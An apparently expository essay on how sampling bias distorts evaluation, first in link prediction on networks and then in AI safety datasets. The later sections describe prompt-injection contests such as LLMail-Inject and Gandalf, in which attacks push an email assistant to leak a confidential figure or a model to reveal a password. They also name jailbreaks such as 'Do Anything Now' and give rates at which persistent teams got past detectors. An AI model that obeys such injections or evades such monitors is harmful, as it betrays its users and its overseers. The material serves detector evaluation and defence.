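Frontier sampling runs many walkers at once. Zhao and colleagues placed 100 of them on random nodes. At each step, the sampler picks one walker with probability proportional to the degree of its current node, moves it along a random link and records that link. Ribeiro and Towsley (2010) proved in *Estimating and Sampling Graphs with Multidimensional Random Walks* that this procedure samples links uniformly in the long run. Starting in many places also makes the sampler less likely to get stuck in one part of the network.

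Forest fire is a randomised form of breadth-first search. The sampler "burns" a random node, records all its links, and then spreads to a random number of its unburned neighbours. In the main experiment the burning probability p is 0.8, so that number averages p/(1 − p) = 4. The original version, in Leskovec and Faloutsos's *Sampling from Large Graphs*, differs in that the fire burns individual links and spreads along them. In the random networks that Kurant and colleagues analysed, forest fire is exactly as biased towards well-connected nodes as breadth-first search is.

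For comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every link the same chance of selection, which reproduces the usual random split. They point out that sampling a real network this way requires already having all of it.

### Lower scores and a different winner

Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for Dimes, a map of the internet with 26,424 nodes and 90,267 links. Each node is an autonomous system, a network run by one operator.

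| Sampler that chose the training links | Common neighbours | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Pure random choice | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Metropolis-Hastings random walk | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Frontier sampling | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Forest fire | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under a random split, the two methods appear about equally good on this network. If a breadth-first crawler had collected the data, preferential attachment would do little better than guessing, and with a forest-fire crawler it would do no better than guessing. On most of the nine networks, all ten methods did best when the held-out links were chosen purely at random.

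The best method also changed with the sampler. Resource allocation won on eight of the nine networks under pure random choice and on seven under the Metropolis-Hastings walk, and it won or tied on all nine under frontier sampling. Under breadth-first search, it was the sole winner only on Dimes. The Salton index won on four networks, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neighbours two nodes share by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them, won on three, and nearly all the methods tied on the power grid. Under forest fire sampling, the Salton index won or tied on seven networks.

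This fits the earlier study fairly well, since both found that dividing by some function of degree helps when a crawler has favoured nodes with many links. But under the simulated crawlers, the Salton index (λ = 0.5) usually performed best, and the Leicht-Holme-Newman index (λ = 1) never did. A milder correction works better apparently because the links a crawler misses are not as unpopular as the least popular tenth.

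Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the make-up of the test sets. They plotted the popularity of the hidden links for three of the networks and the number of neighbours their ends share for another three. The test sets from breadth-first search and forest fire had fewer links with high values than those from the other samplers. Most of the ten scores rise with one or both of these quantities, so the hidden links were harder to tell apart from unlinked pairs.

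That explanation doesn't fit frontier sampling very well. The paper groups it with random choice and the Metropolis-Hastings walk as a sampler whose missing links are easier to predict, yet its results on Dimes are closer to those of breadth-first search. The reason may be dead ends, which are nodes with only one link. A walker that enters a dead end has to leave by the same link, so crossings of that link come in pairs. Over a long run the walkers cross it as often as any other link, but on fewer separate occasions, so it is more likely to go unrecorded. The dead-end node then has no recorded links, and common neighbours and preferential attachment both give the hidden link a score of zero.

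Zhao and colleagues also varied the samplers' settings on three networks. Raising the number of frontier walkers from 100 towards 1,000 improved the AUCs, but they soon levelled off and stayed below those for random choice. Lowering the burning probability in forest fire from 0.8 to 0.2 had a similar effect, except on the airport network at 0.2, where four methods (Salton, Jaccard, Sørensen and Leicht-Holme-Newman) scored slightly higher than under random choice. At that setting the fire spreads from each node to only a quarter of a neighbour on average, so it is a much weaker version of the crawler. Zhao and colleagues considered the difference trivial, and it probably is. But all four methods adjust for degree, and the Leicht-Holme-Newman index had also done better on unpopular links than on average ones in the earlier study.

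Zhao and colleagues concluded in their 2011 preprint that earlier work "overestimated" the performance of these methods. In the abstract of the 2012 journal version, they wrote that their performance "might have been overestimated". The softer wording seems right, since the experiments do not show which sampler produced the networks in the earlier work.

### Two changes at once

Each sampler changes both the observed network and the test links, so the experiments by Zhao and colleagues cannot show how much of a fall in AUC comes from harder links and how much from lost information.

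The lost information could be substantial. Suppose the two ends of a hidden link share a neighbour. After a random split that records 90% of the links, that neighbour still counts towards the score if both of its links to the pair were recorded, which happens about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). After a breadth-first crawl, it counts only if the crawler visited it. If links joined nodes at random, given their degrees, the unvisited nodes would hold about 32% of all link ends once the crawler had recorded 90% of the links (because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10), so only about 68% of shared neighbours would still count. The loss would be larger if the unvisited nodes formed a close group, and smaller if most shared neighbours were hubs that the crawler reached early.

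The study by Zhu and colleagues has a similar complication, because hiding half of the links in the least popular band can remove a large share of the links of a node that has few. But they also ran an ordinary random split and sorted the test links by popularity afterwards, so popular and unpopular test links came from the same splits, with the same 95% of links recorded. The AUCs of common neighbours, resource allocation and preferential attachment still rose with popularity in all four networks. This is better evidence that some links are harder to predict than others, regardless of which other links a crawler misses.

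One could measure the two effects separately by first scoring each link that a crawler misses using the complete network with only that link removed. Comparing the AUC for those links with the AUC for all links, scored the same way, would show how much harder the missed links are to predict. If the AUC for the missed links fell further when they were scored using the crawled network, that further drop would be due to lost information.

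The size of that further fall would depend on how much of the network the crawler had covered. Zhao and colleagues stopped their samplers at 90% of the links, so each test set was the last 10% that the sampler would have reached. Real crawls of large networks often stop much earlier. Gjoka and colleagues' breadth-first crawls reached 2.2 million of the nearly 200 million users Facebook had at the time, or about 1%. Nearly all of Facebook's links were therefore missing, including many between well-connected users, and the crawls had captured very little of the surrounding network from which to predict them.

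## Does a biased sample always make missing links harder to predict?

No, it depends on which links are missing. The crawlers in the 2011 experiments tended to miss hard-to-predict links between obscure nodes. Other collection processes tend to miss links between well-connected nodes, which are usually easier to predict than average, so a random split understates performance. Later studies have varied the bias in both directions. They have also found that measured performance depends heavily on which unlinked pairs the researchers use as negatives, and on whether the test links are chosen at random or are the latest to appear.

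### Adjusting the bias

Bi, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction*, introduced β-sampling, which controls the bias with one number, β. The sampler keeps 80% of a network's links, and the other 20% become the test set. The chance of keeping the link between nodes i and j is proportional to (k_i k_j)^β, where k_i and k_j are their degrees.

β describes the links that stay, so it has the opposite effect on the test set. When β is above 0, the sampler is more likely to keep links between high-degree nodes, so the test links mostly join low-degree ones. When β is below 0, the test links mostly join high-degree nodes. A β of 0 gives an ordinary random split. For example, suppose one link joins nodes of degree 10 and 20, and another joins nodes of degree 2 and 5. Their degree products are 200 and 10, so at any given draw the sampler is 20 times as likely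 to pick the first link to keep as the second when β = 1, and 20 times as likely to pick the second when β = −1.

Bi and colleagues ran this on 45 networks with between 21 and 1,882 nodes, and averaged ten runs on each. Four of their eight methods have a parameter to tune:

- Katz counts all the paths between two nodes and gives less weight to longer ones.
- The local path index counts only paths of two or three steps.
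- The local random walk uses the chance that a walker who starts at one node is at the other after three steps.
- TSAA (transferring similarity Adamic–Adar) starts from a count of shared neighbours and passes similarity along chains, so two nodes score higher if both resemble a third.

With a randomly chosen validation set for the tuning, the AUCs were as follows.

| β | Katz | Local path | Local random walk | TSAA |
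|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (test links join high-degree nodes) | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.786 | 0.529 |
| −1 | 0.816 | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.538 |
| 0 (random split) | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.777 | 0.566 |
| +1 | 0.566 | 0.628 | 0.652 | 0.576 |
| +2 (test links join low-degree nodes) | 0.528 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.574 |

If a real collection process behaved like β = −1, a random split would understate the AUC of Katz by about 0.08. It would overstate the AUC by about 0.18 at β = +1 and by about 0.21 at β = +2. These figures compare different splits of the same complete network. Someone with an incomplete network can only split the links they have, so their random split would not give an AUC of exactly 0.741.

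β can realistically be negative or positive. In the acquaintance sampling that Zhu and colleagues simulated, the missed links were about twice as popular as average, which corresponds to a negative β. A breadth-first crawler corresponds to a positive β.

For most of the eight methods, performance peaked when β was between −1 and −0.5, rather than continuing to rise as β fell. Bi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A missing link between two well-connected nodes is easy to predict because the nodes' many other links provide evidence for it. But when the sampler removes nearly all the links between such nodes, it also removes much of that evidence.

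Some of the low figures at positive β probably come from nodes that have lost all their links. The average degree is below three in 15 of the 45 networks, and Katz scores any pair as zero if one node has no recorded links. The averages might be less extreme on denser networks. Two road networks in the collection also have identical statistics and appear to be the same network.

Bi and colleagues also divide each method's random-split AUC by the highest AUC it reached under any combination of sampling settings. The average ratio ranges from about 0.80 to 0.95 across methods, but the ratio falls below 0.5 on a few networks. They caution that β-sampling uses only degree, whereas real missing links may depend on communities, location or time.

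### Matching the validation set to the test set

Katz's parameter sets how quickly longer paths lose weight, and researchers choose it by trying several values on a validation set. This should work best when the validation links resemble the links the method must find. To test this, Bi and colleagues applied β-sampling again to the links left after removing the test set. They compared a random validation set with a matched one, sampled with the same β as the test set.

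Matched validation barely helped. For the local path index and the local random walk, AUC with matched and random validation differed by at most 0.006 at the five values of β in the table. Bi and colleagues also compared the two on each of the 45 networks at each value of β, which gave 225 comparisons per method. Matched validation did better slightly more often than random validation for the local random walk and TSAA, slightly less often for Katz, and about equally often for the local path index. In one case, Katz at β = −2, matching lowered the AUC from 0.803 to 0.560.

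This is probably because validation links have to be taken out of the training network. At β = −2, the test set has already removed a large share of the links between well-connected nodes, and a matched validation set removes more of them, leaving little of the evidence Katz relies on. Bi and colleagues conclude that a good validation set should resemble the test set and also leave enough information for training, and these two aims can conflict.

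Matching helped TSAA more, raising its AUC at β = −2 from 0.529 to 0.624. With the best validation split for each β, TSAA scored 0.646 at β = −1 and 0.580 at β = +1, so links between well-connected nodes were easier to predict for TSAA too. The opposite trend in the table seems to result from poor tuning.

The best validation split was usually neither random nor matched, but Bi and colleagues identified it from the AUCs on the test links, so it has the same drawback as the λ that Zhu and colleagues chose. Similarly, in *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms*, Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found on 60 networks that choosing a method's parameters on the test set instead of a separate validation set inflated its AUC by 3.6% on average, and by more than 15% for some methods. So the gains from the best validation split are an upper limit on what a researcher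 could get in practice.

### Keeping the test links the same

Changing β changes both the test links and the network left to predict them from, and the simulated crawls of 2011 did the same. He, Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two effects in *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns* (2024). For each run, they drew 20% of a network's links uniformly at random as the test set. They then applied 20 samplers to the remaining links, aiming each time to keep about 64% of the original network, and predicted the same test links from each sample.

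Any difference between samplers in this experiment comes from the information they left for training. The test links are never the ones a sampler would tend to miss, so the results do not show whether those links are easier or harder to predict than average. They also cannot show how far a random split would overstate or understate performance for a given sampler.

The experiment covered 250 networks from six domains (biological, economic, informational, social, technological and transportation) and nine prediction methods. Most of the differences were moderate. Depth-first search, which follows one chain of links as far as it can before turning back, gave slightly lower AUCs than the other samplers for every method and in every domain except transportation, where predictions were poor to begin with. He and colleagues suspect that some structural feature of depth-first samples causes the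 lower AUCs, and suggest that such samples may resemble data on criminal networks, where investigators follow a line of contacts.

Node-based samplers pick a set of nodes and keep only the links between them. In social networks, they gave noticeably higher AUCs than samplers that pick links, which include uniform random sampling. A biased loss of training data can therefore reduce link-prediction performance less than a random loss of the same size.

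Part of the reason may be that a node-based sampler preserves more shared neighbours. If a sampler keeps 80% of the available links at random, it keeps both of the links that connect two nodes to a shared neighbour 64% of the time. A sampler that picks nodes at random has to pick about 89.4% of them to keep 80% of the links, so the two nodes and their shared neighbour are all in the sample about 72% of the time (0.894³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nodes it leaves out have no recorded links, which makes their links very hard to predict.

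The best method changed much less often than in the 2011 experiments. Stacking, which feeds many structural measurements of a pair of nodes into a random forest, had the highest average AUC in 109 of the 120 combinations of domain and sampler. A method based on node2vec, which learns a list of numbers to represent each node, was best in nine, and preferential attachment was best in the other two, once in a tie.

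Stacking can learn which measurements matter in a given network, unlike a fixed score such as preferential attachment. It also had an advantage because He and colleagues trained it on links that the sampler had missed, which someone with only the sampled network would not have. Their advice to start with stacking when the missing-link pattern is unknown seems reasonable, but the 109 wins are for uniformly drawn test links. A method that wins on those might not win on the links a particular crawler misses.

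### Which unlinked pairs to use as negatives

An AUC for missing links also depends on which unlinked pairs serve as negatives, just as an attack detector's AUC depends on the harmless prompts. Most researchers use all the unlinked pairs in a network, or a random sample of them. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, 2015) argues that this makes the task look too easy, because most unlinked pairs are far apart in the network and almost any method can rule them out.

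One of the networks Yang and colleagues study connects physicists who have written papers together. Only 214,616 of its 148.2 million unlinked pairs, or about 0.14%, are two steps apart. Yang and colleagues consider these the most important pairs to sort correctly, because they turn into links more often than pairs further apart. Yet removing all the two-step pairs from the test negatives changed the AUCs of two quite different methods by only 0.2%. One method based on random walks had an overall AUC 36.2% higher than its best AUC at any single distance.

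Choosing the negatives more deliberately can make the problem worse. The organisers of a link-prediction competition on Kaggle built a test set with roughly equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs at each distance. Yang and colleagues recreated this on four networks and compared it with a random sample of pairs. They report that AUC increased by up to 25%, but the largest increase they list, for preferential attachment on a network of computer-science co-authors, is from 0.65 to 0.86, or about a third.

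The ranking of the methods also changed. On the physics network, the random-walk method beat preferential attachment by 0.85 to 0.79 with random sampling but lost by 0.86 to 0.88 with the Kaggle sampling. On a Facebook network, preferential attachment beat the random-walk method by 0.86 to 0.80 with random sampling but lost by 0.98 to 0.99 with the Kaggle sampling. Yang and colleagues object that nobody could reproduce such a test set in practice, because balancing the pairs at each distance requires knowing in advance which pairs are linked.

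Random negatives also differ from real links in the degree of their nodes. A randomly chosen link is ten times as likely to end at a given node with 20 links as at a given node with two, whereas a randomly chosen pair of nodes is equally likely to include either. In a network where 90 nodes have two links each and ten nodes have 20 each, the average node has 3.8 links, but the average node at the end of a randomly chosen link has about 11.5. A method can therefore separate most links from most non-links using only degree.

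In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a score based only on degree can perform almost optimally on the standard test. They therefore proposed a test that corrects for degree, and its results agree better with how well methods do on a recommendation task. Training on the corrected test also made machine-learning models less likely to rely too heavily on degree.

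A method that does well on the ordinary test can lose its advantage on the corrected one. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, studied methods that combine a local score, such as the number of shared neighbours, with a measure of each node's importance in the whole network. When they used all unlinked pairs as negatives on eight networks, their own version improved on every local score they tried, though only some of the gains were statistically significant across networks. With degree-corrected negatives, the gains became losses.

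Researchers should not always correct for degree, because in many networks well-connected nodes do gain more links, and a method that uses this fact is using real information. The biomedical study *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance* warns that scores are too optimistic when the negatives are too unlike the real links and too pessimistic when they are too similar. The right choice depends on which pairs a user of the method will have to tell apart.

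The choice of negatives also affects the results for β-sampling. Bi and colleagues compared every set of test links with the unlinked pairs of the whole network. At β = +1 the test links join nodes of unusually low degree, so any score that rises with degree puts them at a disadvantage against those pairs. If the negatives had matched the degrees of each test set, the gap between β = −1 and β = +1 would probably have been smaller.

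### Testing on later links

When a network grows over time, researchers can train on earlier links and test on later ones instead of simulating a collection process. Two studies compared these temporal tests with random ones and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Train and Test Split Strategies in Link Prediction*, de Bruin, Veenman and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict which pairs of nodes two steps apart would link in the near future. For the random split, they took all the candidate pairs at one moment, recorded which linked in the following period, and divided the pairs at random into training and test sets. For the temporal split, they trained on that period and tested on the next one. They measured average precision, which summarises how many of the pairs a classifier ranks highly actually link.

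Average precision was lower with the temporal split on all six networks. On Ask Ubuntu, a question-and-answer site, it fell from 0.023 with the random split to 0.0046 with the temporal one, an 80% drop. On a network of emails at the company Enron, it fell from 0.016 to 0.012. When de Bruin and colleagues repeated the Ask Ubuntu comparison on ten separate stretches of the data, the averages were 0.025 for the random split and 0.0061 for the temporal one.

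They attribute the difference to the random split, which puts the same nodes at the same moment in both the training and test sets. That is plausible, but average precision also falls when positives are rarer. By the time of the temporal test, the larger network has more candidate pairs but about the same number of new links. The lower base rate may therefore explain some of the drop.

Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett (2025) found the opposite in *Evaluating link prediction*, where methods predicted real future links better than randomly removed ones on almost every network. They tested 58 methods on nine networks with dated links. In one test, they built the network from the first 75% of interactions and used new links from the last 25% as the test positives. In the other, they ignored the dates and removed a random 10% of links. They matched the negatives to the positives by distance, so that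 neither test could benefit from easy, distant pairs. Random removal therefore understated the methods' performance on most of the networks. The clearest exception was a network from the music site LastFm.

De Bruin and colleagues used real future links even in their random split, where only the division into training and test pairs was random. Kalyani I and colleagues instead compared real future links with links they had removed at random. Of their 58 methods, 48 learn from labelled pairs, and they trained and tested these by cross-validation within a single pool of pairs. Their test on future links therefore allows the overlap that de Bruin and colleagues designed the temporal split to reduce.

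The future test also had between two and nine times as many positive pairs as the random one, depending on the network (3,977 versus 441 on one email network). The larger pool would have given the 48 learning methods more examples to train on, so some of their advantage may be unrelated to time. Those 48 methods are also variations on three techniques, which makes the differences look more statistically certain than they are.

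More worryingly, the methods ranked very differently on the two tests for seven of the nine networks. Kalyani I and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For those seven networks the values were extremely low, and a few were negative. Someone who chose a method by testing on randomly removed links would have learned very little about which one best predicts future links.

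Testing on later data does not remove the bias towards well-connected nodes. Yilmaz, Yorgancioglu and Koyuturk (2025), in *Bias-aware training and evaluation of link prediction algorithms in network biology*, found that test links drawn uniformly at random favour nodes with many links, even when the training and test links come from different snapshots of a network. If researchers have studied some proteins more than others, the new interactions in the next snapshot may mostly involve those same proteins.

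Yang and colleagues consider random removal a last resort for networks with only one snapshot. Even for protein networks without dates, they suggest instead building the network from the interactions biologists are most sure of and testing on the less certain ones.

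## How are the prompts in safety test sets collected?

Publishers of safety datasets usually explain where the prompts came from and what they removed, although nobody can simulate the collection of prompts as exactly as a network crawl. Their explanations show that these datasets are biased samples, and that the bias depends on the collection method. For example, a list that researchers write tends to over-represent blatant requests, while a contest over-represents attacks on one particular defence.

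### Lists written by researchers

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings of text. The researchers built it to test attacks that get round a model's refusals, so they needed requests that models normally refuse. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of 388 test instructions, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and two versions of Claude with none. Requests that models recognise as harmful are probably easy for a harmful-request classifier too, so a high detection rate on AdvBench is weak evidence that a classifier will catch subtler requests.

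For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to combine the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then wrote requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. The result was 510 requests, 110 of which come with an image. They also made several passes to remove or alter "dual-intent" requests, which people might make for good or bad reasons. For instance, a request for encryption code could come from a security developer or from someone writing ransomware.

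Leaving these requests out makes sense when testing whether models refuse, because developers wouldn't want a model to refuse all of them. But a harmful-request classifier has to judge them in use, and they are likely to be among the hardest, so removing them tends to inflate its measured performance.

Other choices probably made HarmBench harder. A hundred of its requests come with supporting text, such as a profile of a voter for whom the model should write a personalised email about election fraud. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of these requests and found none, but found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench. Attacks also succeeded considerably more often with the requests that had supporting text than with HarmBench's other requests. Those attacks were on models rather than classifiers, but a classifier may well struggle with these requests too.

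Neither list can contain a kind of harm that its authors did not think of. Both contain only harmful requests, so anyone testing a classifier has to take harmless prompts from elsewhere. The classifier may then learn to tell the sources apart instead of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Public contests

Contests bring in many more attackers but usually give them all the same goal. Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* announced a game for attendees of the DEF CON hacker conference. Mosscap is a spin-off of Lakera's game Gandalf, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Lakera promised to release the data for research, and the announcement does not mention any filtering.

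*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes 279,675 prompts that 15,448 people sent to a version of the game Gandalf over about five weeks. The researchers removed prompts in which a detector found personal information. Players had to find the password to reach the next level, so the prompts sent to the stronger defences come only from people who had already beaten the weaker ones. Someone trying to obtain malware or weapon instructions had no reason to play, and the paper lists the narrow focus on passwords as a limitation.

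The prompts in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) come from a contest in which 839 participants wrote prompt injections for a simulated email assistant. The attacker's email had to make the assistant send a specific message to a specific address or, in one level, send a confidential figure. The contest produced 208,095 unique prompts. Participants knew which defences they faced, and cash prizes rewarded beating the difficult ones early.

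In a second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. They later ran the same detectors on the attacks from both phases that had made the assistant call its email tool. TaskTracker is a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads the email, and the LLM judge is a model prompted to look for injections.

| Detector | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
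|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

A random sample of first-phase attacks would overstate the first text classifier's detection rate on second-phase attacks by about 18 percentage points. It would understate the rate for TaskTracker on Phi-3 by more than 13 points. Each detector was the same in both columns, so the differences come from the attacks. The direction of the error therefore depends on both the detector and how the organisers collected the prompts.

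The detection rate also depends on which submissions are kept. In the first phase, the defences detected about half of the submissions that reached the assistant, but more than 80% of those that made it call the email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. Many of the failed submissions may not have been serious attacks, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one. But a developer who keeps only proven attacks probably keeps the more detectable ones. Keeping only the roughly 3,000 prompts that worked and escaped detection would create the opposite bias.

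### Algorithms, templates and forums

Researchers can also generate attacks automatically. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods, most of them automated, for turning a harmful request into prompts meant to get a model to comply. One of them, GCG, repeatedly changes a string of tokens in the prompt to make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a fairly small model. Other methods use a second language model to write the attack, or insert the request into a template.

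A generated collection contains only the kinds of prompts its methods can produce, and Pfister and colleagues note that automated attacks are often less diverse than human ones. If many prompts come from one template, a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector can classify those test prompts correctly just by recognising the template.

When developers keep only the prompts that succeed, the test set depends on which model they attacked. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on strategies from their contest. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and only ten against GPT-5.2.

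Jailbreaks collected from forums are ones that people chose to share, and the JailbreaksOverTime collection favoured those with the most votes. The most popular attacks are not necessarily the most effective. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat* and identified the seven most prominent jailbreaks in them. They note that many of the jailbreaks are exact copies of prompts circulating online.

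Of the seven, "Do Anything Now" had the most users (531) and the lowest success rate (16%), while "JailMommy" had the fewest users (45) and the highest success rate (71%). The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful when an automatic tool flagged the reply. Seven prompts are too few to establish a trend, but they appear 9,845 times in total, which shows how much repetition a log can contain. Unless someone removes the copies, a random split will test a detector on many jailbreaks that were also in its training data.

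### Logged conversations

Logs contain real prompts, but only from people who used a particular service. The WildChat researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and removed personal information before release. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they expect that many users worked in IT. Links on Reddit probably brought in more people from certain communities, and the lack of registration may have attracted people with toxic requests. People planning serious crimes would presumably avoid a chatbot that asks for permission to publish their conversations.

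OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat. It flagged 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large chatbot log, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared. About 89% of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, so a harmful-request classifier could do well on WildChat but be poor at recognising requests about weapons or hacking.

Even a log of real traffic may need heavy filtering. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations in the later part of an expanded WildChat release. The study uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity behind these spikes.

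Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat* from a random sample of prompts sent over two weeks to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. They dropped prompts of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English prompts. They also kept only the first message of each conversation, so the dataset cannot contain the whole of an attack that builds up over several messages.

### Labels that depend on an earlier filter

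A log of prompts is of little use for testing until someone labels it. Because most prompts are harmless, people may label only those that an existing filter has flagged, which can make a new detector look better than it is. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful prompts and the filter flags 700. A new detector catches 90% of those 700 but only 30% of the other 300. It catches 72% of all the harmful prompts, but a test on the labelled ones would put its detection rate at 90%.

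A rival detector that catches 80% of both the harmful prompts the old filter flagged and those it missed is better overall, but it scores lower on the labelled prompts. The old filter gets a perfect score there because the test includes only harmful prompts that it flagged. If the developer also treats unflagged prompts as harmless, the 240 harmful prompts that the rival catches among them will count as false alarms. Importance weighting cannot correct this, because the unflagged prompts had no chance of being labelled.

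Lin and colleagues used a mild version of this procedure. They ran the prompts through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, and labelled those scoring below about 0.037 as harmless without human review. This rule covered 4,668 of the 7,599 prompts in the first stage of collection. In a trial against human labels, it missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. They evaluated detectors only on prompts that people had labelled.

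The low threshold was essential because at 0.7, the threshold recommended for ordinary use, Perspective flagged only 2.7% of the toxic prompts in the human-labelled test data. If Lin and colleagues had reviewed only prompts scoring above 0.7, they would have left out nearly all the toxic ones.

WildChat also suggests how much one filter can miss. Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. Zhao, Ren and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Someone who labelled only what OpenAI's tool flagged would miss about four in ten of the messages that either tool flagged.

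### Keyword sampling in abusive-language data

Researchers studying abuse on social media had a similar problem before chatbots became common. By one estimate, at most 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample contains few abusive examples. Some dataset builders therefore searched for keywords or topics likely to attract abuse. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six datasets and concluded that such sampling had inflated classifiers' scores.

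The clearest case was a popular set of 16,165 tweets, where many of the sexist tweets were about women commenting on football. A classifier cross-validated on this set reached an F1 of 80.5 (a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms). Removing 25 words that have nothing to do with abuse, such as "commentator" and "football", lowered the score to 74.7. Wiegand and colleagues also ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive.

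The dataset had few authors as well as few topics. A single account posted 99% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could score well by recognising that account's style. When Wiegand and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the other five datasets and tested them on this one, F1 was only 59 to 65.

The six datasets came from different websites, so it was hard to isolate the effect of sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore compared random and topic-based samples from the same source. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. On comments from the platform Civil Comments, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Topic-based sampling lowered the scores, but the source of the text made a larger difference.

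These results don't contradict the earlier finding of inflation. Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on the same kind of sample it was trained on and did not measure how it would do on the rest of the site, so even a low score can overstate its performance there. Their topic-based samples also came from broad collections, where one account was unlikely to dominate. A later position paper, *Implicitly abusive language*, argues that the design of existing datasets makes it difficult for classifiers to learn to recognize abuse that contains no abusive words.

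### How far the comparison with networks holds

The covariance formula applies to both links and prompts because the chance that a case gets into the data can be related to its difficulty. A breadth-first crawler misses hard-to-predict links between obscure nodes, much as HarmBench left out requests whose intent was ambiguous.

But a missing link also removes evidence that a method needs to score other links. Most detectors score each prompt from its own text, so leaving other prompts out of the dataset can change that score only by changing the detector's training data. Running one fixed detector on two collections, as the LLMail-Inject organisers did, is therefore enough to show which attacks are harder for it. Defences that use a person's earlier prompts are an exception. Pfister and colleagues tried one that blocks a whole session after a set number of alarms.

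In one respect, prompts are harder to study than the links of a fully mapped network, because no complete list of prompts exists. Researchers can compare two collections, but they cannot calculate what share of all prompts either one covers or how likely a given prompt was to be included.

Attackers also respond to the defence, whereas building a better predictor of protein links does not change which proteins are linked. In Pfister and colleagues' model, the distribution of attacks depends on both the application and its defence. A new detector's target population therefore changes once attackers start trying to beat it, and attacks collected against an older defence may be a poor guide to the new ones.

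Attackers can also keep trying. The LLM judge in LLMail-Inject detected 99.4% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, but 32% of the teams that tried to get past it and steal the confidential figure from GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded. Across all levels, teams that beat the judge first made an average of 506 unsuccessful submissions, compared with 89 for teams that beat the text classifier. A representative sample of single prompts could accurately measure the detection rate per prompt, but it would not show how many persistent attackers eventually get through.

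## How far do scores fall when a whole dataset is held out?

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a classifier works on prompts from a source absent from its training data. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, ran this test on activation probes that had almost perfect AUCs on random splits. Their AUCs fell by 0.08 to 0.17.

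### Four models and 17 held-out datasets

Fomin pooled 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, along with harmless instructions and emails. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it with a similar one, which left 17 to hold out. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations of one of four language models.

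| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.079 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.153 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.169 |

(Fomin gives the last difference as 0.165, which doesn't match the two AUCs.) The four probes have nearly the same scores under cross-validation, and the Llama probe ranks last there although it came second on held-out datasets.

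For the six datasets that have an official test split, Fomin compared the accuracy of a Llama probe trained on other prompts from the same dataset with that of a probe trained without them.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test split | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
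| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
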